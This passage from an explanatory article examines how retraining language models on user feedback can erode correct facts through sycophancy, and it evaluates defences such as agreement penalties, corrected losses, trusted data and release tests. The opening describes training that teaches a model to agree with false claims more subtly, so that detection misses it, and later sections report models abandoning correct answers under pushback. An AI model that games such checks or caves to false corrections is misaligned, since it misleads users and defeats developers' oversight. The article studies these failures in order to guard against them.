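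The penalty applies only to agreement that the detection program catches. Suppose the program misses a fifth of agreeing answers, perhaps because they endorse the claim through tone or selective emphasis. In the example above, the reference model would then give detectable agreement in 8% of answers, undetectable agreement in 2%, and corrections in 90%. With $k\Delta=3$ and a penalty of $\Delta$, training would raise total agreement from 10% to 35% and teach the model to agree more subtly, with 83% of the agreeing answers going undetected.

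The developer must also know which claims are false, because the penalty applies only to those. If the developer's reference list still names Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital, the penalty will discourage the model from agreeing with a user who says Astana. Applying the penalty to every claim would remove the need for a list, but it would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

The penalty also doesn't directly protect answers to neutral questions. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" contains no claim to agree with, so the penalty does nothing if a pipeline labels "Canberra" as the rejected answer. It also leaves in place any sycophancy the reference model already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three kinds of test. After supervised fine-tuning, the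 models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach assumes that some ratings are wrong without trying to identify them. If a developer believes that a share $\varepsilon$ of preference labels are reversed at random, a standard correction replaces the loss $\ell$ on each pair with

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{swapped}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

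where $\ell_{\text{swapped}}$ is the loss with the preferred and rejected answers exchanged. Averaged over random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss that the right labels would have given.

Users' misconceptions are not random reversals, however. If a share $m$ of the ratings on one question favour an answer, the corrected loss treats the share as

$$\frac{m-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

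With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the loss counts a false answer that 60% of raters favour as though 62.5% did, which slightly strengthens the majority's mistake. If only 10% of raters know that Kazakhstan's capital is called Astana again, the loss counts their share as zero. It therefore removes rare opinions whether they are true or false. The loss also addresses random error, which is the less serious problem because reward models tolerate a good deal of it anyway.

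Ju and colleagues tested a similar loss, which blends each user's label with the classifier's own prediction. It lowered the error rate from 31% to 24% when trolls reversed labels, but raised it from 16% to 19% when users labelled at random. Relying on the model's own predictions would also make an outdated belief harder to correct.

### Trusted data and planted errors

Mixing trusted examples into every round of training limits how far a belief can erode, as in the second toy model, but it also preserves outdated answers. If 10% of the examples are trusted ones that give the name Nur-Sultan, and users correct 2% of the model's Nur-Sultan answers to Astana each round, the model will still answer Nur-Sultan about 85% of the time in the long run. Updating the trusted examples fixes this slowly. If 10% of each round's examples give the new name and the rest copy the model's own answers, the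 old name will still appear in 35% of answers after ten rounds. A developer who has confirmed an update should add many examples of it at once and remove old examples that contradict it.

A developer can also train the model to resist false claims in its prompt. Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to prompts containing reasoning questions, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier replies, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They compared this with the same training without the planted errors. The table shows accuracy when a user suggests a wrong answer. They trained the models on ARC, a set of school science questions, so the other two tests show whether the training also helps on other questions.

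| Model and training | ARC | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 14.4% | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, planted errors | 91.5% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 93.0% | 60.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, planted errors | 94.5% | 56.5% | 34.3% |

The weaker model gained a lot, partly because ordinary training had left it much worse on ARC than it was at the start. The stronger model gained little on science questions and lost almost four points on MMLU-Pro, although planted errors helped it on tests of social reasoning. Nam and colleagues also found that the training didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

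When a developer uses self-distillation, teaching a model to resist false claims in the prompt would improve its answers in the conversation and also protect it during retraining, because a model that stays with "Canberra" after reading the user's reply produces almost no training signal against that answer. But if every suggestion planted in the resistance training is wrong, the model can succeed by rejecting whatever users suggest, so the training should also include true suggestions. A model that has never read about the change in Kazakhstan still cannot work it out by reasoning, and would need to learn to search or to ask the user for a source.

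### Testing facts before release

The user conversations used for retraining are the best guide to which facts to test for erosion, because they show which facts users dispute. A benchmark of random facts can miss erosion almost entirely, because it includes so few of the affected facts. A test of disputed facts is far more sensitive. Suppose retraining erodes 200 of the 2,000 facts that users disputed most often. A test of 500 facts drawn at random from those 2,000 would include about 50 of the eroded ones, and getting those wrong would lower the score by ten percentage points.

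Developers should ask the model a neutral question about each fact many times, both before and after retraining. With 100 answers each time, a drop from 95 correct to 80 is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. They should compare the new version with a fixed early version as well as its predecessor, since errors can grow by small amounts in each round. They should also test facts that no user disputed, to show the effect of the rest of the training.

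A second part of the test should add pushback. Blank and colleagues' method is a useful example because it averages results over 11 objections of varying force. However, they kept only questions that every version answered correctly at first, whereas a developer looking for erosion needs to keep the questions that the new version now gets wrong.

The measured effect of preference training can depend on the test. In Blank and colleagues' test, preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers from 12% to 32%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages, the model's rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a single objection, while Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The harsher test may have left less room for preference training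 to raise the rate. A developer who ran only the harsher test could have missed a large change in how the model responds to ordinary objections.

A pushback test should include true corrections of wrong answers too. Without them, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. The answer key also needs dates and regular updates. If it still lists Nur-Sultan as Kazakhstan's capital, a model that has correctly learned "Astana" will appear to have lost a fact.

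When a developer wants a model to learn an update, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend testing whether the model believes the new fact as well as whether it can recall it. In their experiments, models that gave a new fact as true while internally favouring the old one tended to do worse on unrelated questions. The researchers trained models only on false facts, but a true correction that contradicts a firm belief might have the same effect. If so, training on "The capital is Astana" alone would be riskier than training on articles that explain when and why the name changed.

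When a test finds erosion, the developer can return to the previous weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Doing so also discards every true correction in the update. If the developer kept a record of which conversations went into each version, it could remove the suspect ones and train again.

### Which defences treat the two corrections alike?

The table follows the two replies through the main defences, assuming that the model firmly believes both "Canberra" and "Nur-Sultan".

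| Defence | "No, it's Sydney" | "No, it's Astana" |
|---|---|---|
| Search of current sources | Rejected | Accepted |
| Judgement by the model, without a search | Rejected | Probably rejected |
| Limit on each account | Accepted, with limited influence | Accepted, with limited influence |
| Filter on users who often contradict the model | Accepted if the user's other claims look normal | Rejected if the user corrects many outdated facts |
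| Persona-vector screening | Probably flagged | Possibly flagged |
| Loss corrected for random errors | Suppressed if few users say it | Suppressed if few users say it |
| Trusted data in every round | Counteracted | Counteracted until the data is updated |
| Training on planted errors only | Resisted | Probably resisted |

Only searching current sources reliably separates false corrections from true ones. Trusted data, the agreement penalty and release tests can also do this, but only if someone keeps the facts behind them up to date. The other defences limit users' influence, which protects a model that is usually right but slows correction when the model is wrong.

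### Should users teach a model facts at all?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues make the strongest case for learning from users. They note that automated judges often miss fixes that came from users' feedback, and suggest that the feedback may therefore contain information that isn't in the models' weights and that developers couldn't get by training one model on another's answers. Residents know about a changed bus timetable before any website lists it, and specialists notice errors that a general fact-checker would miss.

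The case against training directly on users' claims depends on whether the developer can check them. For a fact like Australia's capital, the developer can consult a reliable source, so training on users' claims adds risk and almost no knowledge. For a bus timetable, users may be the only source, which makes their claims more valuable but leaves the developer unable to tell a true correction from a false one. This favours using objections to find errors in checkable facts, and keeping uncheckable claims out of the weights.

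Developers can still use claims they cannot check by storing them outside the model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents a searchable memory and left their weights unchanged. The agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each and could write a short rule for later use after each attempt. In one condition, they learned only whether they had succeeded. After a failure, they could record what to avoid but could not assert a solution they had no way to verify. In another condition, they also received the verified solution after each failure.

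Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory, 10.3% with the memory and feedback only on whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received solutions. The memory also helped across models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated.

An external memory has clear advantages for disputed facts because a developer can store who made a claim and when, rank it below official sources, and delete it without retraining. A false entry can still do harm, since models often adopt wrong answers that appear in their prompts, but it affects only the conversations that retrieve it. It is uncertain how well this would work with corrections from the public, because the feedback in Tablan and colleagues' experiment was always accurate. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.
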